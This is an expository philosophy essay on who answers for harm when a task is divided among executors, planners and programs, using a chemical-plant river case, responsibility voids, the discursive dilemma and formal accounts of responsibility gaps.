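# Accountability When a Task Is Divided: Individuals, Planners and Machines

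## What it means to answer for part of a task

Moral philosophy, law and the study of organisations all face the problem of who is accountable when several people each do part of a job and the combined result harms someone. Whoever is accountable for an outcome can properly be asked to explain it and, if the explanation fails, be blamed or sanctioned. It is easy to tell who that is when one person did the whole job, but people disagree when forty people did it on instructions from a forty-first. Some hold that accountability always rests with an individual once the task is divided finely enough. Others reply that whoever planned, assigned or commanded the work is accountable too. Part of the disagreement is about the word "responsible", which has several meanings that can apply to different people when a job is divided.

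### The river

A chemical plant, for example, cleans its used solvent in a treatment unit before the water flows out to a river. Worker A drains solvent into the unit, which is safe as long as the unit is running. Worker B switches the unit off for servicing, which is safe as long as nothing is draining into it. Planner P schedules both jobs for the same night. The solvent runs through the idle unit untreated and poisons the river.

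P is the planner, meaning whoever or whatever divides a task into subtasks and assigns them. A planner can be a commander, a manager, a designer or a computer program. A and B are executors, who carry out the subtasks. A foreman who only reads P's schedule aloud at the start of the shift is an intermediary, someone who passes on an instruction without originating it or carrying it out.

P's schedule is a task allocation, which gives each subtask to a role or person and fixes the order of the work. *Organizational Structure and Responsibility* (Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, 2006), a paper on teams of software agents, represents an allocation as a string of subtasks, each tagged with the role that must achieve it. A semicolon between two subtasks means "and then", and an ampersand means "at the same time". If *d* is draining and *s* is servicing, the plans *d ; s* and *s ; d* both leave the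 river clean, provided the unit is running again before anyone drains. The plan *d & s* poisons the river. All three plans contain the same subtasks, so the harm comes entirely from their relative timing, which neither A nor B chose.

### Senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several senses. As *Hart on Responsibility* recounts it, the captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, but he was drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" means that he had a duty because of his post, and the second means that he caused the loss. Hart distinguished four senses (role, causation, liability and mental capacity), but divided tasks call for a slightly different list.

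Causal responsibility is having brought something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but whether they are morally responsible for it is a separate question.

Responsibility for a role or task is a duty that exists before anything has gone wrong. A member of a journal's editorial board who has a paper to review is responsible for that review even if it never gets written. Royakkers and colleagues use the same editorial board to distinguish having a duty and causing an outcome from being blameworthy, which means being an appropriate person to blame. In their example, the chairman forgets to tell a member to review some papers within a week, the member does not review them, and the board may miss its deadline. The member's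 inaction caused the problem, but the member is not blameworthy because, on their definition, blame requires that the person knew, or could have known, what the inaction would lead to.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what one did. It is weaker than blameworthiness, since a person can have this duty without deserving any blame. A careful driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars may owe the parents an account of what happened, even though no driver could have stopped in time. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, still considers this duty serious, since it may bring a duty to apologise. Philosophers use the word "answerability" in different ways, and some mean something close to full moral responsibility.

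Finally, legal liability is exposure to the penalties or payments the law attaches to an event, and it can fall on things that nobody would call wicked. A court can fine an oil company for a spill without deciding whether a company is a moral agent. The political theorist Dennis Thompson uses this point in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) to cut short a long philosophical debate.

At the plant, A and B are both causally responsible for the poisoned river. Each also did their task on the right night, and suppose they did it with great care. If we judge them only by their tasks, neither did anything wrong.

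### When a person is responsible for an outcome

Moral responsibility for an outcome, as opposed to an act, has a fairly standard set of conditions. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees give three, which they take from "folk ethics". First, the person must be an agent, able to act intentionally and to tell right from wrong, so a sleepwalker is not responsible for the mess in the kitchen. Second, the person's conduct must have contributed causally to the outcome, so someone who had no part in the assassination of President Kennedy is not responsible for his death. Third, the person must have had a reasonable chance to act otherwise. A bank teller lacks that chance if stopping a robbery would mean a serious risk of death.

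Most accounts also make responsibility depend on knowledge. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) accepts that it matters whether a person knew, could have known or should have known where an action might lead. Its formal model avoids most of the difficulty by assuming that everyone knows which combinations of actions produce which outcomes, but not what the others will do. This fairly describes A and B if both understand how the treatment unit works.

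The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry surveys serious critics of two of these conditions. Harry Frankfurt challenged the requirement of an alternative by imagining a man, Jones, who decides on an act for his own reasons while a second man, Black, stands ready to make him do it at the first sign of hesitation. Black never has to intervene, so Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Christopher Kutz challenged the causal requirement with the Allied bombing of Dresden. The raid used far more aircraft than were needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could plausibly say that one bomber more or less made no difference. Kutz would base the pilots' accountability on the intentions with which they took part. Neither objection helps A or B much, because nobody stood ready to force them and the river would be clean if either had stayed at home.

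What dividing a task does is put pressure on all four conditions, though not equally.

Of the requirements for responsibility, causation holds up best when a task is divided. Under the ordinary test, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when more people contribute than the harm requires. Suppose two workers drain solvent that night and either load would have been enough. Each can then say that the river would have been polluted anyway. Braham and van Hees therefore use the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Each worker's load passes this test, because the load and the idle unit together suffice, and the idle unit alone does not. Thompson gives a different argument against the same excuse. Saying "If I hadn't done it, someone else would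 have" shifts responsibility to a substitute, but the substitute could say it too, and so could the next in line, until no one is responsible.

A generous test of what counts as a cause admits many causes. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Leveson and Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Each person's failings might not have killed anyone without the failings of the others.

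Dividing a task does the most damage to what each person knows. Royakkers and colleagues observe that a person doing a task alone has all the information about it, whereas people who share a task may not know the whole plan or what the others have done. Even when somebody does know, the person who acts may not find out. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but they did not object because their captains believed that the cruiser's advanced Aegis system gave its crew information they lacked.

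In Thompson's view, however, ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake still has no excuse, on this view, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

When a task is divided, a person may be able to act otherwise but see no reason to. A could have refused to drain the solvent, but the job looked harmless to A. For Braham and van Hees, the condition is met if the person could have chosen an action less likely to contribute to the harm, even if they could not control the harm itself. On that reading, the alternative to consider is whether A could have telephoned B before opening the valve. It is much harder to say whether everyone who opens a valve can reasonably be expected to make such a call. People higher up often protest that they had no choice, but Thompson advises against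 taking them literally. They usually mean that they did not choose their range of options, which leaves the question of what was realistically available within it.

A and B still seem to be moral agents, since they are as sane on the night shift as at any other time. If one person had switched off the unit and then drained solvent into it, anyone would ask what that person was thinking. But when two workers divide these steps, it may be that neither ever thought of draining solvent into a unit that was off, in which case the question applies to neither of them. Part of a task can also be given to something that is not a moral agent, such as a program.

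Some lists of conditions also include wrongdoing. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination by genetically modified crops, has one such list. This condition is awkward for the river case, because there is nothing intrinsically faulty about draining solvent into a treatment unit or servicing one. Braham and van Hees make the same point about herders who together ruin a common pasture, since there is nothing intrinsically faulty about bringing livestock to graze.

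### Four ways to poison it

So far P's state of mind has been left open, and a great deal turns on it.

Suppose P wants the river poisoned, knows what the combination will do, and uses two workers, A and B, who suspect nothing. P then meets every condition on the list, including wrongdoing, without touching a valve or a switch. Most people would readily blame P, but it is uncertain whether A and B owe anyone even an explanation.

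Suppose instead that P is careless, and fills in the two jobs without comparing them. P did not know that they clashed, so whether P is to blame depends on whether P should have known. Thompson's standard counts against P here, because anyone who draws up schedules can expect this kind of mistake. P looks blameworthy, though less so than the poisoner.

In a case without P, the draining and servicing departments choose their nights separately and happen to pick the same one. Braham and van Hees describe a similar case in which two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had an option with a smaller chance of failure, so on their account neither friend is morally responsible for the failed meeting. This makes it a responsibility void, an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Likewise, if each department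 picks one of seven nights, and the other is equally likely to pick any of them, the chance of a clash is one in seven whichever night it picks.

The verdict depends, though, on how far back one looks. The friends could have settled the place when they made the appointment, and the departments could have shared a calendar. Since both could have done something a week earlier, it is not obvious that the void exists.

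In the last version, a scheduling program chose the night. Many philosophers doubt that a program can be a fitting target of blame. Himmelreich describes "merely minimal agents", which can decide and act in a thin sense but cannot be responsible for what they do. On his definition, there is a responsibility gap when such an agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same would have been. It is doubtful that a simple calendar script is even a minimal agent, though a more capable system has a better claim to be one. The last condition is met, because a careless human scheduler would have been responsible. The claim that no one is responsible is disputed, since someone bought the program, someone set its rules, and someone may have had the job of reading its output before the shift began.

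### Many hands

Thompson (1980) named this general difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that the two usual responses, the hierarchical one, which assigns responsibility to whoever is at the top, and the collective one, which assigns it to the group, distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson preferred to examine each person separately, asking what that person caused and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, and expected many of the familiar excuses to fail.

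Thompson's later work is more guarded about how fully individual blame can account for a harm. Even after we identify everyone who made a mistake and give each a fair share of blame, the harm may be out of all proportion to the sum of their faults. For example, a few ordinary errors can together cause an enormous oil spill.

The problem itself is also ambiguous. Thompson describes a difficulty in identifying who is responsible, so there may be a responsible person whom a better inquiry would find. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define the problem more starkly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For them, it occurs when one can reasonably hold the group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible. On that definition, a better inquiry would not find a responsible member, because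 there isn't one.

An inquiry could establish every fact about the night at the plant, including the minute when A opened the valve, and still not settle Thompson's question. It would still have to decide whether someone always answers for what happened to the river, and whether that is A, B or P.

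## The claim that accountability always comes down to an individual

The claim that accountability always comes down to an individual may mean three things. The bearer claim is that only individual persons can be morally responsible, so the company that owns the chemical plant is never to blame for the river. The coverage claim is that at least one individual is responsible for every wrongful collective outcome, so some individual must be to blame for the river. The division claim is that once each subtask has one person who answers for it, such as A for the draining and B for the servicing, there is no accountability left to assign.

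People who doubt that a company can be guilty may assume that some employee must be, and then look for the employee whose step went wrong. Each of these moves needs its own argument.

### Only persons can be responsible

The philosopher H. D. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, defended the bearer claim soon after the Second World War, when theologians were writing about universal sin and people were arguing over the guilt of Germany. Lewis called group responsibility a "barbarous notion". The argument runs roughly as follows:

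1. To be morally responsible is to be an agent who can act rightly or wrongly, and who is morally better or worse for it.
2. Nobody becomes morally better or worse because of what somebody else chooses to do.
3. So agents are morally responsible only for their own conduct.
4. A group or a social structure is an abstraction, with no conduct beyond what its members do.
5. So only individual persons are morally responsible, each for their own conduct.

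Lewis thought that giving up the second premise would destroy morality, because praise and blame would then fall on everyone alike. Practices that look like shared guilt have other explanations. A teacher who cannot find the culprit may punish the whole class because it works, but that does not make the quiet children guilty. A Prime Minister who "takes the blame" for a Chief of Staff is following a rule of government. A Prime Minister who encouraged the wrongful policy is morally accountable, but for their own encouragement.

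Lewis's main example is a burglary carried out by a habitual criminal and a reluctant novice. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim tempts them into it and supplies information, someone else covers their escape, and a receiver disposes of the goods. Lewis counted several crimes here, not one, and held that each person's guilt is proportionate to their part. The acquaintance never enters the house and might escape the law, yet could be the worst offender of the five. The bearer claim therefore does not excuse a planner like P.

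The word "proportionate" can mislead, however. In Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", a village of about 300 people stones one of its members to death. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* uses the story to test the idea that participants divide the blame among themselves. If they divided it equally, each villager would have 1/300 of the blame for a death, and nobody would be responsible for a murder. Anyone could then avoid responsibility for a murder by recruiting enough helpers.

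Lewis can avoid this result. If there are as many wrongs as wrongdoers, there is no fixed amount of blame to divide, and each villager is guilty of throwing a stone with intent to kill. Lenk and Maring (2002), in *Responsibility and Technology*, similarly hold that people can share moral responsibility but cannot divide it. They recommend saying that one person is more responsible than another rather than assigning percentages.

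*Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* describes a case that is harder for Lewis. Stringer brings about Mouzone's death through Omar, who freely pulls the trigger. The article compares this with a version in which Stringer fires the gun himself. It argues that acting through another free agent does not in itself affect how blameworthy Stringer is for the killing, and that Omar is presumably fully blameworthy too. Lewis would say that Stringer answers for the instigation and Omar for the shooting. The two accounts might assign the same amount of blame, but they disagree about whether Stringer answers for the death or for instigating it. The same question arises about anyone who plans what others carry out.

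Critics of the bearer claim can also attack the fourth premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* traces the resistance to group blame in Lewis and the sociologist Max Weber to two ideas, that groups cannot form intentions and that they cannot be blameworthy in the sense morality requires. Hans Lenk (1998) rejects both in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, holding that corporations act intentionally at a level of their own and have a moral responsibility that does not reduce to their members'. Others have used the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes commit a group to a conclusion that most of its members reject, to argue that there are group agents.

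In *Collective Responsibility*, R. S. Downie agreed with an earlier defender of group responsibility that we cannot always reduce a collective's responsibility to that of individuals, but denied that what is left over is moral responsibility. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) goes further and denies that a group can be responsible for a harm when its members are not.

This dispute matters less for A, B and P than one might expect. Even Lenk thinks that a corporation's responsibility does not replace anyone else's, so blaming the company too would not excuse anyone who is already to blame.

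### Joint action without a group mind

Lewis says little about what turns several people's conduct into a joint undertaking. Seumas Miller, who also holds that only persons are responsible, has a theory of this. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, states it as five conditions, which two people lifting a piano onto a truck would meet:

1. Each intentionally does their own part.
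2. Each does it if and only if they believe that the other has done, is doing or will do the other part.
3. Both have the same end, the piano on the truck, and act in order to achieve it.
4. They mutually and truly believe that both are doing their parts.
5. They mutually and truly believe that the second and third conditions hold.

The second condition applies only relative to the shared end, since someone who is also lifting for exercise might carry on alone. Miller calls the end "collective", but it exists only in the heads of the two individuals, who share it because a single state of affairs, this piano on this truck, would satisfy them both. Philosophers such as John Searle and Margaret Gilbert think that "we intend" has a meaning that no set of "I intend" statements can capture. Miller's theory does not rely on any such meaning. Miller also denies that existing robots can bear moral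 responsibility, alone or jointly, because they cannot recognise moral considerations.

In *Collective responsibility and counter-terrorism*, Miller and Feltes (2021) build an account of responsibility on this theory. Each participant is individually responsible for their own contribution and nobody else's. The participants are also jointly responsible for the end they bring about, meaning each is responsible for it on condition that the others are too.

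Organisations combine joint actions in layers. In a battle, the infantry jointly take and hold ground, the tank crews jointly destroy the enemy's guns, and the pilots jointly provide air cover. The results of these three joint actions contribute to a fourth, winning the battle. Soldiers who never meet can therefore be jointly responsible for the victory, as long as winning was one of their aims. A soldier who fought only to avoid being shot for desertion may not share that responsibility. Within such a structure, Miller and Feltes assign more responsibility to leaders and less to people who acted under coercion.

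People can also contribute to a joint action one after another. For example, detectives investigate a bombing and hand their evidence to prosecutors, and a jury later reaches a verdict. The detectives and the jury must not do each other's jobs, yet both work towards convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. People with strictly separate tasks can therefore share an aim, and on this theory a detective could not treat a wrongful conviction as solely the jury's responsibility.

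In *Seumas Miller*, the philosopher András Szigeti (2015) finds the approach promising but some of its distinctions unclear. Miller says that people can be fully responsible for an outcome even if their contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient for it, but are only partially responsible if they made a tiny contribution among a very large number of people over a long time. Szigeti asks whether anything separates the two cases except the number of people. Miller also describes responsibility as "diminished" when other people's actions intervene, and Szigeti sees little difference between this and partial responsibility, except that the actions happen in sequence.

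They disagree, for instance, about thieves who each steal one screw from a ship, which then sinks, killing people. Miller suggests that if a morally justified law makes each thief fully liable for the deaths, one might argue that each is also fully morally responsible for them. Szigeti replies that each thief is only partially responsible for the deaths. In Szigeti's view, each is fully responsible for breaking the law, and would be even if nobody else had stolen a screw and nobody had died.

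Szigeti also thinks that joint responsibility may be redundant. If two people are supposed to lift a computer onto a truck and one does not cooperate, that person is responsible for the failure. If neither cooperates, each is responsible for not doing their part, and there is nothing left for them to be responsible for together. Miller had argued that the two might both try and fail because even their combined strength is too little, in which case they are collectively responsible for failing. Szigeti doubts that people are responsible for being weak, and argues that if they fail because they cannot agree on how to lift the computer, each is responsible for their own stupidity or stubbornness.

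This seems right about the computer example, where (leaving weakness aside) the whole task fails only if someone fails at a part. But a task can also fail when every part succeeds. Szigeti accepts that when each contribution is blameless on its own, there is an argument for starting with the group's responsibility for the harm and working down to its members. The river example seems to fit this description when P is merely careless, since neither A nor B did anything wrong.

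Miller's theory does not settle that case either. A and B may share the aim of keeping the plant running, but nobody aimed to poison the river. Miller and Feltes define joint responsibility for outcomes that people intend or otherwise aim at, and say only that it "perhaps" covers foreseeable ones too.

### Whether somebody is always responsible

The bearer claim says that if anything is morally responsible for an outcome, it is a person. This can be true even if nothing is morally responsible, just as "If anyone left the gate open, it was one of the children" can be true when the wind blew the gate open. One can therefore accept the bearer claim and still wonder whether anyone is to blame for the river.

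Let *R(x, o)* mean that *x* is morally responsible for outcome *o*. The bearer claim is that, for all *x* and *o*, if *R(x, o)* then *x* is an individual person. The coverage claim is that for every wrongful collective outcome *o* there is some individual person *x* such that *R(x, o)*. These claims differ because, if nobody were ever responsible for anything, the bearer claim would still be true, but a single wrongful collective outcome would make the coverage claim false.

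Lewis would sooner have given up moral accountability altogether than accept collective responsibility, if the difficulties with individual responsibility proved insurmountable. Lewis also held that people are guilty only of conduct that they themselves considered wrong. By that standard A and B are innocent, and so is a P who merely forgot to compare two lines of a schedule. This rule is more lenient than Thompson's, which still counts against a careless P. Lewis similarly held that we cannot judge human wickedness by poverty and war until we have asked what each individual could reasonably have done about them.

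An argument for the coverage claim therefore has to deal with excuses. The best version is perhaps this:

1. Every collective outcome comes about through what individuals do or fail to do.
2. If the outcome is wrongful, and not just unfortunate, somebody failed in a duty to prevent it.
3. Only individuals can have such duties.
4. At least one of those who failed has no adequate excuse.
5. So at least one individual is responsible for the outcome.

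The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Thompson's criticism of the usual excuses makes it plausible in many cases, but the coverage claim is about every case. When the draining and servicing departments separately choose nights that happen to clash, each can say that no other night would have been safer. A defender might answer that the clash is a misfortune, not a wrong, so the claim does not apply. But if "wrongful" only means that somebody is to blame, the claim is true by definition and does not help an inquiry.

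The coverage claim does not entail the bearer claim either. Someone who agrees with Lenk about corporations can still believe that whenever a corporation is to blame, at least one person is too.

### Adding up the subtasks

The division claim goes further than either of these, because it says where to stop looking. Its best argument treats a task as the sum of its parts:

1. Carrying out a task consists in carrying out its subtasks.
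2. Each subtask has one person who answers for it.
3. If people answer for every part of something, then between them they answer for the whole.
4. So once each subtask has its person, there is no accountability left to assign.

Some cases fit the claim well. Lenk and Maring retell a story about a village of wine-growers who want to thank their clergyman. Each agrees to pour two litres of their best wine into a barrel, but the first glass drawn at the celebration is pure water. Lenk and Maring ask whether everybody is responsible, or each to a certain degree. A list of the individual wine-growers seems a good enough answer, since each of them cheated and the barrel contains exactly what they put into it.

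The river case is different because A and B can each account fully for their own step, but neither can say why the two jobs fell on the same night. Suppose an inquiry questions them. A explains that the schedule put draining on that night, and that the valve and hoses were in order. B explains that the schedule put servicing on that night, and that switching the unit off was the correct first step. The third premise is false because the timing did the harm, and it was not part of either subtask. Lenk describes something similar on a larger scale in the forests of Europe, where sources of pollution that are fairly harmless by themselves can together do great damage.

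The version in which P deliberately poisons the river shows that the division claim does not follow from the bearer claim and the coverage claim. This version is consistent with those two claims because P is a person and is responsible. But if the list of subtasks contains only draining and servicing, someone answers for every subtask and P still does not answer for anything.

The main objection to stopping at A and B is that dividing a job, coordinating the parts, checking them and joining the results are also tasks, so a complete list of subtasks includes the planner's. Checking can matter as much as the work it checks. According to Lenk and Maring, three inspectors approved changes to the cargo-door lock of a DC-10 airliner in 1972 although nobody had made the changes. The aircraft crashed in 1974.

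The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 depended on how people combined the results of different tasks. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's rockets, warned that rubber sealing rings could break in freezing weather. They had done their own task correctly. Others had to weigh the warning against the reasons for launching. Robert Lund, a senior engineer, at first supported the warning, but his superior, Jerry Mason, told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Lund gave in, the launch went ahead, and seven astronauts died.

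A defender of the division claim can accept all of this and reply that the planner is one more individual with one more task. Once the list includes P and whoever checks and authorises the schedule, it again has one name for every task. The reply doesn't require a group mind, and Lewis would have had no reason to object to it.

That may be the best reply available, but it greatly weakens the division claim. The claim seemed to imply that if we divided a task finely enough, accountability would end up with the people who carry out the steps. If the reply is right, some of it stays with the person who divided the task, however small the steps become. Finer division even gives that person more to answer for, because more pairs of steps could clash. Two steps make one pair, ten make 45, and forty make 780.

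The planner's task also differs in kind, because it concerns the whole outcome. We can judge whether A drained the solvent properly without knowing what B was doing, but to judge P's schedule we have to ask what the two jobs would do together. So saying that P answers only for P's own task comes close to saying that P answers for what happens to the river. The two are not quite the same, since a careful planner can be unlucky. But Lewis's principle that people answer only for their own conduct narrows a planner's accountability much less than an executor's.

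It is also unclear when a list of tasks is complete. Suppose nobody at the plant had the job of checking the schedule for clashes. The defender can say that the division claim applies only to complete lists, and that this one was missing an entry. But if a complete list must include every task whose neglect could spoil the result, nobody could be sure of having one until after the accident. Making the list is also a task, so someone has to answer for leaving the check off it, and someone else for giving that person the job. This chain seems to end only with a person whose duty to look after the whole did not come from anybody's list, and there may be no such person when two departments plan separately.

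### One name for each task

Naming one person for each task is still useful in practice, because that person knows what they have to do and cannot shift the blame to the group afterwards. Lenk warns of "Large Committee Irresponsibility", in which members feel less responsible as the committee grows. Lenk and Maring therefore want as much individual responsibility as possible, with as much law as necessary. They also suggest that firms appoint an official devil's advocate and consult outside experts, which would make specific people responsible for looking for mistakes.

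When duties are unclear, people can shift blame to one another. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal. John Ladd writes in *Bhopal* that the Americans and the Indians blamed each other afterwards, as did the company and the government. A clear record of who was supposed to do what might at least have narrowed the dispute.

Ladd nevertheless warned against treating moral responsibility like a job description. Responsibility for a task excludes other people, so if closing a valve is one worker's job, it is not another's. But any number of people can be morally responsible for those the valve protects, and one worker's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. The division claim, that because each task belongs to one person, nobody else has anything to answer for, rests on confusing these two kinds of responsibility.

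An anecdote about Bhopal in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Proactive Responsibility* (2019) illustrates the danger. After the disaster, someone asked a worker who had seen an open cut-off valve why he had not closed it at once, as safety procedures required. He replied that it was a job for the next shift. The textbook says this may not have been a moral fault but did show a lack of care and compassion. Lenk and Maring's rules would probably support a harsher judgment, since they generally put universal moral responsibility ahead of responsibility for a role or task. The worker may well have been right about whose job it was, but the people living near the plant were in the same danger on either shift.

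## Group outcomes for which no individual is responsible

The coverage claim is that every wrongful collective outcome has at least one individual who is responsible for it. The counterexample philosophers discuss most is a committee whose members all vote honestly.

### A pay cut nobody wants

In Philip Pettit's example, the employees of a company must decide whether to take a pay cut to buy a safeguard against electric shocks. Suppose a committee of three, Lena, Mark and Nora, decides for everyone. They agree that the cut makes sense only if the danger is serious, the safeguard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. They vote on each condition separately.

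| | Is the danger serious? | Would the safeguard work? | Is the pay cut bearable? | So, take the pay cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mark | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nora | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each question passes by two votes to one, which commits the committee to the pay cut. But each member thinks that one of the three conditions fails, so all three would have voted against the cut if asked about it directly. This is the discursive dilemma, which Pettit uses in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* to show that a group can reason together in two ways. The members can debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or they can vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. With the first method, this committee would agree that the danger is serious, the remedy works and the pay cut is bearable, and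 then reject the cut. With the second, it is consistent but accepts a pay cut that none of its members wants.

Suppose it uses the second method, and some of the lower-paid workers can no longer pay their rent. If they ask who is to blame, Lena can truthfully say that she opposed the cut and never thought the danger was serious, and Mark and Nora can truthfully give similar answers.

### Blaming the committee

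Pettit concludes that no member is responsible for the pay cut, and that we must hold the committee itself responsible. One practical reason is that if we never held groups responsible, people could organise their affairs so that nobody answered for the results.

Pettit also thinks that some groups are fit to be blamed. Pettit's 2007 article *Responsibility Incorporated* argued that corporations have the autonomy, normative judgment and self-control that responsibility requires. The committee helps to show why someone might credit a group with autonomy, because nobody could work out whether the committee supports the pay cut by counting the members who do. Christian List and Pettit developed this idea in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* reduces the case to two premises, that corporations are conversable agents (roughly, agents one can reason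 with) and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for what they do.

Peter French had reached a similar conclusion in 1979 with a different argument. A company has an organization chart and rules for what counts as a company decision. French argued that when people act within this structure, the company also acts, for its own reasons.

*Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* objects to the view that corporations are morally responsible because they have autonomy, normative judgment and self-control. By the same reasoning, it argues, corporations in a liberal democracy should also have the vote. Someone could reply that the vote depends on something else, such as having a life that laws can make better or worse, but then an agent's moral standing depends on more than those three capacities.

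A more common worry is that blaming the group excuses its members. List and Pettit would answer that the group's responsibility is additional to whatever its members bear, as Lenk also held. That is a good answer when some member is at fault. But in the committee's case the members are supposed to bear none, so all the blame falls on the committee, which has no money except the workers' and cannot change how it acts unless Lena, Mark and Nora change how they act. The members may, however, bear more responsibility than their votes suggest if they chose to vote on three separate questions knowing that this could produce a result they all opposed.

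### Voting against one's own opinion

Braham and van Hees deny that this is a void, because each member could have voted in a way less likely to contribute to the cut. Nora thought the pay cut unbearable, but she also voted that the danger was serious and that the safeguard would work. If she had voted No on either of those questions, the motion would have failed. The same is true of Lena and Mark, so all three are responsible.

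This reply requires Nora to say that a danger is slight when she believes it is serious. Braham and van Hees think such strategic voting is reasonable, and they call Pettit's case a "normative void" because the problem arises only if a moral rule forbids such votes. The rule has some merit, since a safety committee is not much use if its members misreport dangers. But Nora also had an honest alternative, which was to point out before the vote that the method might commit the committee to a cut that nobody wanted.

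Even when members may vote dishonestly, there can still be group decisions for which no member is responsible. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) study committees that answer a list of yes-or-no questions by majority vote. They assume that members may vote as they like and have no idea how the others will vote. One vote is better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids the decision whenever the other vote would, and sometimes when the other would not. A member is responsible for a decision if a better vote for avoiding it was available. By this test, every member of a committee like Pettit's is responsible for the pay cut, because the best way to avoid it was to vote No three times and none of them did.

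Their counterexample is a committee of three experts on farm policy. The committee votes on whether a policy would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The government should adopt the policy only if it creates no inequality and produces a surplus when society needs one and none when it doesn't. If all three experts vote that the policy creates no inequality and produces a surplus, but that society does not need one, the committee rejects the policy.

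An expert who wanted to prevent the rejection could have voted that there would be no surplus, which would have made the last two answers match. But if the other two experts had both said that society needs a surplus and had split on whether there would be one, this vote would have caused a rejection that the original vote avoided. No other vote does at least as well as the original in every case. Each expert therefore did as much as they could to avoid the rejection, and on this account nobody is responsible for it.

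The void arises because a Yes on the surplus question sometimes helps the policy and sometimes hurts it. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that no void can arise when each answer always pushes the decision in the same direction, as it does on the pay-cut committee. The farm case also depends on the experts voting without knowing each other's votes. If they had talked first, they could have agreed on votes that would pass the policy, just as the two friends who missed each other could have agreed on a place to meet.

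### Two keys

Computer scientists have studied such cases more generally, as part of research on how people and machines make decisions together. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) represent a decision as a tree that branches wherever somebody has a choice. If several people act at the same point, their combined actions determine which branch is followed. Every path ends in one of two outcomes, Yes or No.

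They then define responsibility by what a person could have guaranteed. Let *win(a, o)* be the set of points from which person *a* can make sure that the outcome is *o*, whatever anyone else does. One finds this set by working backwards from the ends of the tree:

1. Every end point with outcome *o* belongs to *win(a, o)*.
2. An earlier point belongs to it if *a* has an action there after which every possible next point belongs to it.

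Naumov and Tao call a person counterfactually responsible for a Yes if, at some decision point on the path to it, that person could have guaranteed a No. Responsibility for a No requires that the person could have guaranteed a Yes. This is a strict reading of "could have done otherwise", because being able to reduce the chance of the outcome is not enough. They call a responsibility void a "responsibility gap", whether or not a machine is involved.

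The first example is the launch of an American nuclear missile. The President must order it, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are twelve feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both.

If the missile is launched, all three people are responsible, since any of them could have stopped it. If an enemy attacks the United States and the President gives no order to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the missile staying in its silo. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused to turn a key, and the officers could not have guaranteed one either. Nobody is responsible, either, if the President gives the order and both officers leave their keys alone.

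In a second example, a university dean has to make an unpopular decision. The dean can decide Yes or No, or pass the question to a committee of three, which settles it by a secret majority vote. No committee member can guarantee either result, since the other two might outvote them, so on this definition no member is responsible. The dean could have guaranteed either result before handing the question over, so the dean alone is responsible in every case, even when all three members vote the same way.

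### Someone who could have decided either way

Naumov and Tao call a person a dictator at a point in the tree if that person can guarantee either outcome, Yes or No, from there. The dean is a dictator at the start. In a senate with two members and a Vice President who breaks ties, the Vice President is a dictator after a tied vote. If the senators agree, there is no dictator, and nobody is responsible for the result. Naumov and Tao prove that a mechanism has no voids exactly when every path from the start to an end passes through a point with a dictator. They call such a mechanism an "elected dictatorship" because different choices along the way can make different people the dictator.

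It is easy to see why a dictator on every path prevents voids. Whatever happened, that person could have brought about the opposite.

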